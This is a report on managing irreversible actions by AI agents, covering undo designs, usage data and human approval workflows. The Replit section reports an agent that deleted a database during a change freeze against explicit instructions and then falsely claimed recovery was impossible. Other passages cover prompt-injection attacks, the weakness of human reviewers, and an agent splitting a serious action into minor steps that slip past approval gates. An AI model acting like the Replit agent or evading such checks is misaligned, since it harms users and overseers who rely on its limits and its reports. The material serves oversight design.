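Few firms will test every tool this way, so most would rely on a list made by someone else. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to other software. The registry lists 333 tools as R0, 115 as R4 and only 31 as R1.

The protocol lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only, as destructive or as reaching outside systems. The researchers translated these marks into classes and compared them with the registry's classes for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, or about a quarter. For 41 tools, the maker's marks would have required approval but the registry's class wouldn't. For another 20, only the registry's class would have required approval, and ten of those were classed as irreversible in the registry but marked as read-only by their makers. Some disagreement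 was unavoidable because no combination of marks translates into R2. The comparison can't show which label is right, since the registry is a draft that the researchers wrote with AI assistance.

The human review they report is too weak to settle this. Sufi, one of the two coauthors, rated nine tools one at a time and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for the other 139. His ratings matched the registry for 75 of the 148 tools and were higher for 67. The matches are not independent agreement, and the researchers don't present them as such. The AI's proposals also contained errors. For example, one rated a browser search tool R0 even though the tool can write its results to a file.

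The 51% match rate is lower than it would be across the whole registry because the sample contained unusually few R0 tools. With the registry's actual mix of classes, the rate would be about 74%.

The result for R1 is more worrying because the suggested policy lets an agent make changes in that class without asking. The sample included all 31 R1 tools, and Sufi moved 30 of them into classes that require approval. Even if Sufi was wrong about half of those 30, a firm that used the registry unchanged would let its agent make many changes that are harder to undo than the label suggests. A firm could reasonably treat an R1 label as a reason to test the undo procedure, and require the agent to ask for approval until the procedure has worked.

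### Do the classes save reviewers any work?

In recorded agent runs without an attack, the system based on the classes would not have reduced the number of approvals, although a finer grading should in theory require fewer than a crude rule. The researchers used recordings of agents, all running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two public sets of test tasks. Across the 1,209 runs without an attack, the class-based system would have required 1,904 approvals. A simple rule that lets an agent read freely but requires approval before it changes anything would have required 1,895.

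Most of these runs (1,112) were customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. In every one of them, the agent asked equally often under both rules. The small difference came entirely from 97 runs of other tasks, such as sending workplace messages.

This is probably because the system required approval for every action rated R2 or higher, and nearly every change a customer service agent makes is at least R2. Treating a refund as compensable rather than irreversible saves no work if a reviewer has to approve it either way. The suggested policy would also allow a budget for R2 actions, which might considerably reduce the number of approvals, but the researchers didn't test one.

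Both rules would have interrupted the agents often. Under the class-based system, only 119 of 770 undisturbed runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a request for approval. The recordings can't show how people would have answered the requests, or whether the agents would then have done something else.

The system did better against attacks, in which hidden instructions try to make an agent misbehave. In the 29 runs where the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action, the system would have stopped that action in all 29, and the simple rule in 18. All 11 extra cases depended on one feature, which treats a visit to a website as a possible leak once the agent has read data. A firm could add that feature to the simple rule without grading its tools.

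### From sagas to agents that book travel

A firm needs a plan to compensate for actions it can't reverse exactly. The basic method is still the saga, which pairs each step of a job with a compensating step. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) designed it in *SAGAS* to stop long database jobs from holding up short ones, so it lets other users work between the steps. The drawback is that these users can see and act on a finished step before anyone knows whether the whole job will succeed.

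Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to language-model agents. If step $T_j$ fails, the system runs the compensating steps $C$ for the earlier ones in reverse order:

$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \ldots,\ T_{j-1},\ \text{failure of } T_j,\ C_{j-1},\ \ldots,\ C_2,\ C_1$$

Their example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. Suppose the agent has made the first four bookings below when it finds that the return flight is full. The prices and fees are invented for illustration.

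| Step | Booking | Price | Fee to cancel | Order of cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight to Berlin | $1,100 | $200 | Fourth |
| 2 | Hotel in Berlin | $600 | $0 | Third |
| 3 | Train to Cologne | $80 | $40 | Second |
| 4 | Hotel in Cologne | $300 | $150 | First |
| 5 | Flight home | Not available | | |

The agent cancels everything and gets back $1,690 of the $2,080 it spent, leaving $390 of residual harm. Cancelling in reverse order keeps the bookings consistent if something interrupts the process, since a traveller who still has the flight can find another hotel, but a hotel booking is no use without the flight.

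The agent could also have lost less by booking in a different order. If it had tried to book the flight home straight after the flight out, it would have had only one booking to cancel, at a cost of $200. A firm designing a sequence like this should start with the steps most likely to fail and leave those that are expensive to cancel until late. These aims conflict here because the flight out is both likely to sell out and expensive to cancel. An agent that can hold a seat for a few hours without paying avoids the conflict.

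The reported tests of SagaLLM don't show how well such cancellations work, because no agent cancelled a booking in them. The tests were four planning exercises about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, some with a disruption partway through. In one, an accident near the airport tripled travel times at 1 p.m. The model DeepSeek R1 produced a new plan that sent a driver to the airport just after 1 p.m., although he had already left there with his passengers. An agent that makes this mistake after a failed booking might cancel the wrong things, so it is sensible to keep the record of completed steps outside the language model, as SagaLLM does.

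Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also call the plan from OpenAI's o1 model feasible. Their overall comparison uses ratings such as "always" and "rarely" instead of counts, so readers can't tell from it how much SagaLLM improves on a language model alone.

### An agent that undoes its own repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that repairs faults in cloud services and takes back any repair that makes things worse. One agent plans and carries out the repair, and a separate undo agent can reverse it. The system measures the severity of a fault as

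$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

where $A$ is the number of active alerts, $V$ the number of broken service guarantees, $L$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights $w$ reflect how much each matters. Before a repair, the system records the current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If severity is no higher than before, the repair stands, and otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands from last to first.

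In one example, severity starts at 15. An upgrade raises it to 22 while a service is switched off, then brings it down to 11, so the system keeps the upgrade. With a faulty version of the software, severity rises to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. The system judges only the end result, because many good repairs temporarily make things worse.

The system also blocks or replaces commands that it can't reverse. When an agent tries to delete a file, for example, the system moves the file to a backup area. A firm can do the same with much simpler agents, such as one that archives customer records instead of deleting them.

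Chen and colleagues prove that severity between repairs never rises above its starting level. The proof assumes that every undo restores the recorded state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. They acknowledge that a perfect undo is still difficult when a repair affects an application's own data or outside systems. The temporary rise to 30 is also hidden only from the other agents, and the later return to 15 does not help a customer whose order failed in the meantime.

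STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of test problems. That figure counts successful repairs, so it doesn't show how often the undo worked. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, grades this evidence two levels below results from systems in everyday use. It adds that, for agents of this kind, even the results from everyday use all come from the companies that built the agents.

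### When the agent doesn't know what happened

SagaLLM and STRATUS both must determine which steps have taken effect, but this isn't always clear. Suppose an agent charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription. The payment service takes the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives only an error, and if it retries the charge, the customer pays twice.

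*UndoBench* runs each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with the confirmation of an action lost. In the main test, two small Llama models carried out 12 business tasks, including payments, messages and database changes. They completed 84% of the normal runs. When the confirmation was lost, they got the right result in only 47% of the cases they had completed normally. With a simple rule of retrying after an error, 53% of all runs ended with a duplicate, such as a second charge. Larger commercial models also did much worse after a lost confirmation.

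The usual remedy for duplicate actions is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when an agent repeats a request, so the receiving service can recognize and ignore the repeat. The three tasks where the service supported keys, including a wire transfer, produced no duplicates. On five tasks where the service had no protection, every run produced a duplicate, with or without a key. Across all 12 tasks, the results were too uncertain to establish that keys helped.

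Whether an agent can safely repeat a payment therefore depends mostly on the payment company's software. A firm can ask about this before it connects an agent. If the software doesn't support keys, the agent should check whether the first payment went through, and leave the case to an employee if it can't find out.

### The Replit deletion

Lemkin's experience with Replit in July 2025 shows what can happen when nobody has tested recovery and the user asks the agent about it instead. The agent deleted a database during a freeze on all changes, despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, according to a post of his that the AI Incident Database quotes.

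The agent had in effect described an R1 action as R4. The earlier state was on record, Lemkin could restore it himself, and there is no report that an outsider relied on the gap in the data. His instruction to the agent protected him much less than the saved copies did, because the agent could ignore an instruction but hadn't removed the copies.

The false claim could still have caused damage. According to Replit's description, quoted in The Stack, a rollback removes all edits the user or the AI made after the restored point, along with any later database changes. Restoring a whole file has the same weakness. If Lemkin had believed the agent and spent two days re-entering the records, a later rollback would have erased that work.

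Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun to separate test databases from live ones automatically and was working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent now searches the company's documentation before answering such questions. That should make its answers more accurate, but documentation can be incomplete, as the Git tests showed. An agent that wrongly promised a working rollback would be more dangerous than Replit's, because the user might then approve the deletion. It is safest to restore a test copy before the agent gets access to the live database, and again whenever the backup system changes.

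### What tests on local copies leave out

A failed undo in a test is strong evidence that an action is hard to undo, because test conditions are easier than those in a working business. The researchers knew exactly what the agent had changed, and in Waghmare and Sufi's tests nobody edited anything while an undo was running. For the same reasons, a successful undo is weaker evidence that the action can be undone in a working business. The researchers also chose cases that seemed likely to reveal problems, so their results can't show how often an undo fails in practice.

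The tests also can't show how customers react, because no real customers took part. Restoring a price list takes the same few seconds whether or not anyone has read the wrong prices. In a real business, an hour of wrong prices might lead 40 people to buy elsewhere and three to demand a price that was listed too low, and the restored file would show neither.

The tests also leave out regulators. A test that checks only files would count a clinic's restored patient records as a complete success, even if the clinic still had to report a breach. Such a test also does not show whether a regulator would accept a corrected tax filing without a penalty.

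A simulated test can miss how other firms respond to a cancellation. In a simulated booking system, a cancellation succeeds as soon as the software returns the right message, but a real hotel might refund the money three weeks later, keep a fee or claim that it never received the request. A firm can test some of this by agreeing with a supplier to place and cancel ten small orders, then recording how much money comes back, how long the refund takes and whether any goods arrive anyway.

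Controlled tests work for orders because the supplier can consent and the stakes are small. A lender can't reasonably falsely report a hundred borrowers as in default to see how many lose a flat. For changes to a person's status, it has to learn from past mistakes, so it needs records of how each one harmed the person and how long the correction took.

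## Usage data: how often agents act irreversibly and who checks

A lender's records of its own mistakes cover one agent in one business. Few organisations can see how often agents at many companies take irreversible actions. Anthropic can, because other companies' software uses its Claude models through a paid connection called an API. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from this traffic.

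Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. The article gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action and puts the exact definition in an appendix. Someone who thinks a second email can make up for the first would count fewer irreversible calls.

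### How far to trust the figures

A Claude model made all these classifications. Anthropic validated them against internal data where it could, but its researchers couldn't read the customers' data because of privacy rules. Irreversible calls are so rare that even a small error rate could distort the count. If the model wrongly labelled one reversible call in 200 as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 would actually be reversible. The model could also have missed irreversible calls, since it judged each call without seeing the whole sequence it belonged to.

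The researchers also couldn't separate real use from tests. They couldn't tell, for example, whether the financial trades Claude ordered ever took place, and they believe many apparent data thefts were security exercises.

Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Because the researchers sampled calls, an agent that edits files 200 times counts for far more than one that pays a single invoice. This helps explain how only 0.8% of calls can be irreversible when 21% of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are classed as irreversible. A company whose agent handles refunds can expect a higher share than 0.8%.

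The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When the researchers checked by hand, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported a human when there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a customer's message even though nobody is supervising the agent. The figures may also miss some oversight, because Anthropic can't see whether employees at the companies using its models review the agent's work later.

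The article doesn't give the number of irreversible calls that had a human involved. If the rate was the same as in the rest of the sample, about 2,200 of the irreversible calls had no human involved. That number could be much lower if companies assign people to the riskiest actions.

### A small share of calls can do most of the harm

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, eight of them irreversible, and gets 2% of each kind wrong. If a reversible mistake costs $1 to fix and an irreversible one costs $500, the expected loss is about $20 from the reversible calls and $80 from the irreversible ones. The irreversible calls are 0.8% of the total but cause about 80% of the expected loss.

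The share of calls also understates how often a piece of work includes an irreversible step. Anthropic found in separate economic research on Claude Code, its programming agent, that each user request set off about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible and they occurred at random, a request that set off 10 actions would have an 8% chance of including at least one irreversible action, and a request that set off 100 would have a 55% chance. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so some users would encounter them daily and others almost never.

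Counting calls one at a time also leaves out cascades. In the earlier example of a wrong stock count, the agent's call would look reversible, and the purchasing system's order wouldn't appear in the sample because Claude didn't make it.

### How supervision changes

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, so it could compare new users with experienced ones. A session consists of turns, and in each turn the agent works until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The last row of the table comes from the API sample and compares simple tasks with complex ones.

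| Measure | New users or simplest tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval for any action | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |
| API calls with apparent human involvement | 87% | 67% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also heavy users, who may have wanted more automation from the start.

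The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that users were preventing harm. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Even experienced users interrupted only about 9% of turns.

Agents also stop on their own. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. However, only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

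The drop from 87% to 67% on complex tasks is more worrying for a business, since a long task gives an agent more chances to do something irreversible. The drop is partly because approving every step takes longer when there are more steps.

### How well people review

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only 1% of the requests were dangerous. Measuring how well people review requires including requests that are known to be bad.

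Anthropic tested how often people reject dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on programming tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. They rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

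Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check in its "auto mode", which looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Automated check blocks | Automated check allows |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejects | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 |

The check blocked 89% of the commands. If the testers had also reviewed the 116 commands it allowed, they would have caught only six more, raising the total to 89.6%.

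A reviewer this weak often isn't worth paying for. In the earlier new-supplier example, a perfect reviewer prevented an expected loss of $6,000 at a cost of $1,000. One who caught 13.6% of the bad suppliers would prevent an expected loss of only $816.

Reviewers in a company could do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database. Anthropic designed the test, and it benefits if customers let its agent work for longer. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison accepts that approval fatigue is real and that the automated check is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

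Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

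### Independent evidence

Independent data on reviewers are scarce and mostly concern programmers. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to their latest tenth.

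The reviewers may have had good reason to relax, because the agents could have improved over those months, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because reviewers had more work waiting. A firm that requires approval could therefore wait longer for reviews and get less scrutiny from them.

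People who check an agent's finished work carefully may still pay little attention to what it does along the way. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't, so warning employees about past incidents may not be enough. The sample wasn't representative, and the answers were self-reported.

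Reviewers did much better than Anthropic's testers in an experiment on agents that do more than their task requires. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that participants in the human-approval group approved 96 of the 238 excessive actions they saw and stopped the other 60%. The experiment used seven such actions, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. People may look harder when they keep finding mistakes, which would make a rare mistake by a generally reliable agent the hardest to catch.

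The same experiment tested whether people could avoid repeated requests by writing permission rules in advance. In the first 94 valid responses, the group that wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-approval group. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Reviewers also often can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking; in 31, the request for permission was uninformative; and some had both problems. For example, a request to run a short installation script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. These reports can't show how often review fails, because people rarely report a file that an agent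 handled correctly.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most requests in real products show a single line of raw command. Some products instead ask the user to approve a whole plan. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject many of those plans because they prefer another approach, but the rejections show that people don't approve everything they are shown.

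None of these studies measured how often employees catch an agent's wrong refunds or unjustified account suspensions, so a firm would have to measure that itself.

### Approving each action or watching the agent

Based on its February data, Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It prefers rules that focus on whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene. The evidence on approval fatigue supports Anthropic's case against requiring approval for every action.

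An interruption prevents harm only if it comes before the action becomes irreversible. The typical Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds. If the agent sends an email in the first five seconds, a user who interrupts at the end of the turn is probably too late to recall it. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, last more than 45 minutes, and few users are likely to watch the screen the whole time.

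How much monitoring can achieve therefore depends on how long an action can be undone. Suppose an employee looks at an agent's log every ten minutes and recognises every mistake. If the firm can recall an email for 30 seconds, the employee will look in time in only 5% of cases. If it can cancel a payment until the next afternoon, they will always look in time. Monitoring is enough for the payment, but someone needs to check the email before the agent sends it.

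Programming may also make monitoring look better than it would elsewhere. Anthropic notes that people can test and compare software before releasing it, while in other fields checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. An employee who watches an agent reject insurance claims may not notice a mistake until a customer complains.

Anthropic's argument is compatible with requiring human approval for selected actions. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for Claude Code customers on several plans, but it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. If an agent made 2,000 calls a day and 0.8% of them were irreversible, requiring approval only for those would produce 16 requests a day. A reviewer could spend several minutes on each and look up the customer's record before deciding.

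Fewer requests may not be enough, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The request should also describe the result in words the reviewer understands, such as "pays $4,000 to an account we have never used". A firm can test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a fake request that does nothing even if they approve it. If they catch only three of 20 fake payments, the firm can automatically block payments to new accounts until someone has verified the account details.

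## Applying the five signals, and where they fail

Reviewers can spend several minutes on each request only if they receive few. The firm could choose which actions should wait for approval by scoring each kind of action on the five signals. Three invented decisions at an online marketplace show how this works and where it fails.

### Three scored decisions

One agent suspends a seller on suspicion of fraud. Another tidies the fraud team's file of notes on past investigations and overwrites the only copy. A purchasing agent orders $50,000 of garden chairs, and the marketplace can cancel the order without charge for 14 days.

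In the table, 0 means a signal is absent, 1 means its effect is limited, and 2 means its effect is strong. The scores are illustrative, and another rater could reasonably choose different ones.

| Signal | Suspend the seller | Overwrite the only copy | Order the chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externality | 2: buyers find the shop gone | 0: only the fraud team uses the notes | 2: the supplier receives the order and sets stock aside |
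| Status change | 2: the seller may no longer trade | 0: nobody's standing changes | 0: nobody's standing changes |
| Financial commitment | 1: the marketplace owes refunds on open orders | 0: no money or promise | 2: a $50,000 contract |
| Cascade | 2: software removes listings and cancels open orders | 0: no other software reads the file | 0: nothing ships for 14 days |
| Latency | 1: an employee can lift the suspension the next day, but sales stop at once | 2: the old text is gone as soon as the agent saves | 0: there are 14 days to cancel |
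| Total | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The chair order scores twice as high as the overwritten file, even though the marketplace can cancel the order with one message and can't recover the old notes. The signals mostly concern effects that spread beyond the firm's control, but losing a file can do lasting harm without such a spread.

### Three ways to combine the scores

If the marketplace adds up the scores and requires approval for totals of 5 or more, a person checks the suspension but not the file. Lowering the cut-off doesn't solve this, because any cut-off low enough to include the file also includes the order.

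The marketplace could instead require approval for any decision that scores 2 on at least one signal. All three decisions would then need approval, which is unnecessary only for the order. Requiring approval whenever any signal is present would give the same result for these three, but it would also cover the many everyday actions whose highest score is 1.

Suppose the marketplace's agents take 1,000 actions a day, in this invented mix:

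| Action | Number a day | Total score | Highest score | Lasting harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an account | 600 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Send a routine delivery message | 300 | 2 | 1 | Little |
| Pay a small refund | 60 | 3 | 1 | Little |
| Upgrade a customer's plan | 25 | 3 | 1 | Little |
| Place a large order with free cancellation | 5 | 4 | 2 | Little |
| Suspend a seller | 8 | 8 | 2 | Serious |
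| Overwrite an only copy | 2 | 2 | 2 | Serious |

The rules then give these results:

| Approval required for | Approvals a day | Serious actions missed | Approvals with little to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A total of at least 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| A total of at least 2 | 400 | 0 | 390 |
| A highest score of 2 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Any signal present | 400 | 0 | 390 |

At five minutes each, 400 approvals a day take more than 33 hours of work, and 15 take 75 minutes. The longer queue would also cause approval fatigue.

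The highest-score rule does well here partly because of the mix of actions. Suppose an agent also moves some sellers from weekly to monthly payouts, and a rater gives this a 1 on every signal. The total of 5 would lead to a review, but the highest score wouldn't, even though a small seller might be unable to pay for new stock. The marketplace could use both rules and require approval for any action that scores a 2 on any signal or totals at least 5.

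Recorded agent runs show a similar trade-off. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, requiring approval only for high-severity actions would have led to 1,087 approvals in runs without an attack, 43% fewer than requiring it for every change. But it would have stopped only nine of the 29 harmful actions they could trace to an attack, half as many as the stricter rule. A marketplace that raises its cut-off to save reviewers' time will probably miss more of the actions that need review.

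### What published guidance adds

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* offers a better option for the chair order. It sorts actions into three tiers. An agent carries out "autonomous" actions, which are low-risk and reversible, on its own. It also carries out medium-risk "notify" actions, but an operator is told about them. Only "approve" actions, which are high-risk or irreversible, wait for a person. If the marketplace puts the order in the notify tier, the agent can place it at once and an employee has 14 days to object. This helps only if somebody reads the notification, which didn't happen with Knight Capital's warning emails.

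AWS tells companies to base the tiers on impact and reversibility but gives no method for judging either. The five signals could help with that.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consulting firm Capgemini, recommends keeping a register of "consequential events" that records why each action matters, how reversible it is, who must approve it and where to take a dispute. Filling in the register takes longer than choosing a number, but a colleague can challenge a written reason much more easily than a score of 1.

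The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's government agency IMDA, comes closest to requiring approval whenever any one signal is present. It suggests approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything a user has chosen to check. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. If the marketplace took these examples literally, its reviewers would have to approve all 300 delivery messages.

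Unusual behaviour suggests that an agent may have made a mistake, but not that the mistake would be hard to undo. IMDA gives the example of an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. A firm can use this kind of warning alongside the five signals.

| Signal | World Economic Forum | IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | Permissions for external communications and data exports | Access to external systems, and messages sent to outsiders |
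| Status change | Permission for "identity changes", which it doesn't define | No separate factor |
| Financial commitment | Permission for financial actions | Payments, contracts and sales |
| Cascade | A risk to assess before release | A risk, illustrated by a wrong stock figure that leads to wrong orders |
| Latency | Time limits for escalation that match the agent's speed | A risk that agents act too fast for anyone to stop them |

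Status change has the weakest support. "Identity changes" could mean only changes to login accounts, so a lender that relied on either list might not realise that marking a borrower as in default needs special care.

The overlap on the other four signals is some reassurance that those signals matter in practice, but the two documents aren't independent. The playbook cites the Singapore framework, which cites an earlier report in the World Economic Forum's series. Both documents also draw mainly on advice from companies and experts.

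### Destroyed information

The highest-score rule included the overwritten file only because the rater gave it a 2 for latency. Another rater might think nobody needs the notes this week and give it a 0. The file would then score 0 on every signal, and the agent could overwrite it without approval under any of the rules.

A sixth question would deal with this: does the action destroy or use up something the firm can't replace? A tested copy would score 0, an outdated copy 1, and no copy 2. The question also covers losses that people may not think of as deletion. For example, restarting a suspicious program clears its memory, which may hold the only evidence of an attack.

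The new question raises the file's total from 2 to 4, still below the cut-off of 5. If the marketplace uses totals, it should therefore require approval for any decision that scores 2 on the sixth question, whatever its total.

To judge whether an overwrite is hard to undo, software has to check before every overwrite whether another copy of the data exists. This takes little work if the firm already keeps old versions of its files, but it may be difficult for a ten-year-old database that nobody fully understands. The firm could instead make a new copy each time, but it would then have to pay for storage and protect the copies, and it might have to find and delete them if a customer asked it to erase their data.

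Keeping copies may also save reviewers less time than expected. Waghmare and Sufi simulated this for 59 recorded cases in which an agent added text to a file. In 15 cases, a saved copy would have allowed exact restoration, so the agent no longer had to ask for approval. Only one of the 15 came from a normal run, and the other 14 came from runs with hidden instructions meant to mislead the agent. The firm could have restored all 15 files, but a reviewer who saw the requests might have noticed the attack and stopped whatever the agent did next.

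A backup should count as tested only after someone has restored it, because a rehearsal can reveal that it stopped working months ago. The World Economic Forum tells companies to test before release whether they can pause the agent, withdraw its access and roll back its work. If two employees each spend half a day on these tests every quarter, the work takes four working days a year.

### Overlapping signals, divided actions and small effects

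The suspension's total of 8 includes some consequences twice. Buyers find the shop gone because software removed the listings, and the marketplace owes refunds because software cancelled the open orders. If the rater counts these consequences only under cascade, the scores for externality and financial commitment fall to 0 and the total to 5, which just reaches the cut-off.

Using the highest score avoids the problem, since double counting cannot raise it above 2. If the marketplace wants to use totals, raters have to list the consequences and put each under only one signal. This takes longer, and two raters may still sort the same list differently.

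An agent can also do something serious in several steps that each look minor. Suppose it hides a seller's products from search one category at a time, then pauses the seller's adverts and delays the next payout. Each step might score no higher than 1, but together they have much of the effect of a suspension. This could happen without the agent intending to avoid the gate, for example if it responds to a series of small warnings about the seller.

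The marketplace can deal with this by scoring everything its agents have done to the same seller over, say, the past 30 days. *POLAR* does something similar for a sequence of tool calls, calculating both a hard veto and a cumulative loss. The marketplace would have to keep a reliable history of each seller across all its agents. It would also get false alarms about sellers who had several unrelated changes in one month, and miss steps spread over a longer period.

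If the steps are divided between agents, permissions matter as well. The World Economic Forum recommends that an agent called by another have only the permissions that both of them hold. An agent that isn't allowed to suspend sellers then can't do so by calling one that is. Some legitimate handovers will also fail under this rule, and a person will have to complete them.

Small effects spread across many people are harder to notice, because no one person's history looks unusual. If a faulty rule moves 4,000 sellers down one place in the search results, each may lose only a few sales. A cumulative limit like the one that works for refunds could count affected people instead of dollars. It should cover all the agents together, since agents that share a language model may all make the same mistake at once. But the limit would also stop a correct change in postage rates that affects every seller.

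### Unknown answers and disagreement between raters

When a rater doesn't know whether an action can be undone, the firm should assume it can't. If 50 of the marketplace's 1,000 daily actions used a tool that nobody had scored, this rule would add 50 approvals, or more than four hours of work a day. The marketplace can limit the extra work by having someone score each new tool within a few days.

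The firm also needs a default for requests that nobody answers. IMDA suggests denying an action if the supervisor can't be reached or no approval policy covers the action. AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or using a safe default. Denial isn't always safe, though, because denying a request to hold a suspected fraudulent payment lets the payment go through.

Even raters who know a tool well can disagree about it. In the Waghmare and Sufi review, some differences between the human rater and the draft labels came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it. For example, changing a delivery date may automatically send the customer a text message. One rater might score only the change in the firm's record and give externality a 0, while another might include the message and give it a 1. The researchers' convention is to grade the change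 and ignore incidental notifications, but they acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

Written examples would settle many of these cases. For the rest, the marketplace could have two people score each kind of action separately and use the higher score. Suppose each rater scores 10% of the actions that deserve a 2 as a 1, and 10% of those that deserve a 1 as a 2. If their mistakes are independent, the higher score will be too low for only 1% of the actions that deserve a 2, but too high for 19% of those that deserve a 1. The marketplace would therefore require more unnecessary approvals, in addition to doing twice the rating work. The benefit is smaller if the two raters are on the same team and tend to make the same mistakes.

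### Why a team might score low

The team that builds an agent often knows the most about what it can do, so that team is a natural choice to do the scoring. But the team also benefits from low scores, because the agent then works with fewer interruptions and can be released sooner. If the agent wrongly suspends a seller, the seller bears most of the loss and customer support does some of the repair work.

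A case study in the IMDA framework shows how hard it can be to judge a company's own scores from outside. Dayos, a Singapore software company, replaced its IT ticket software with an agent built on a platform it makes. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
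|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts used in bookkeeping | Act after an engineer approves |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible but permission modifications as hard to reverse. The case study doesn't explain the difference, although granting someone access usually changes their permissions. Dayos audits a sample of the actions it classes as fully reversible every two weeks. If the agent wrongly gave an employee access to a payroll folder, the employee could copy the files before the audit, and withdrawing access wouldn't remove the copies.

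The case study gives the savings in licence fees ($121,000 a year) but not the number of mistakes the agent made. Dayos chose the scores itself and benefits if the agent handles more tickets, though it may have good reasons for its scores.

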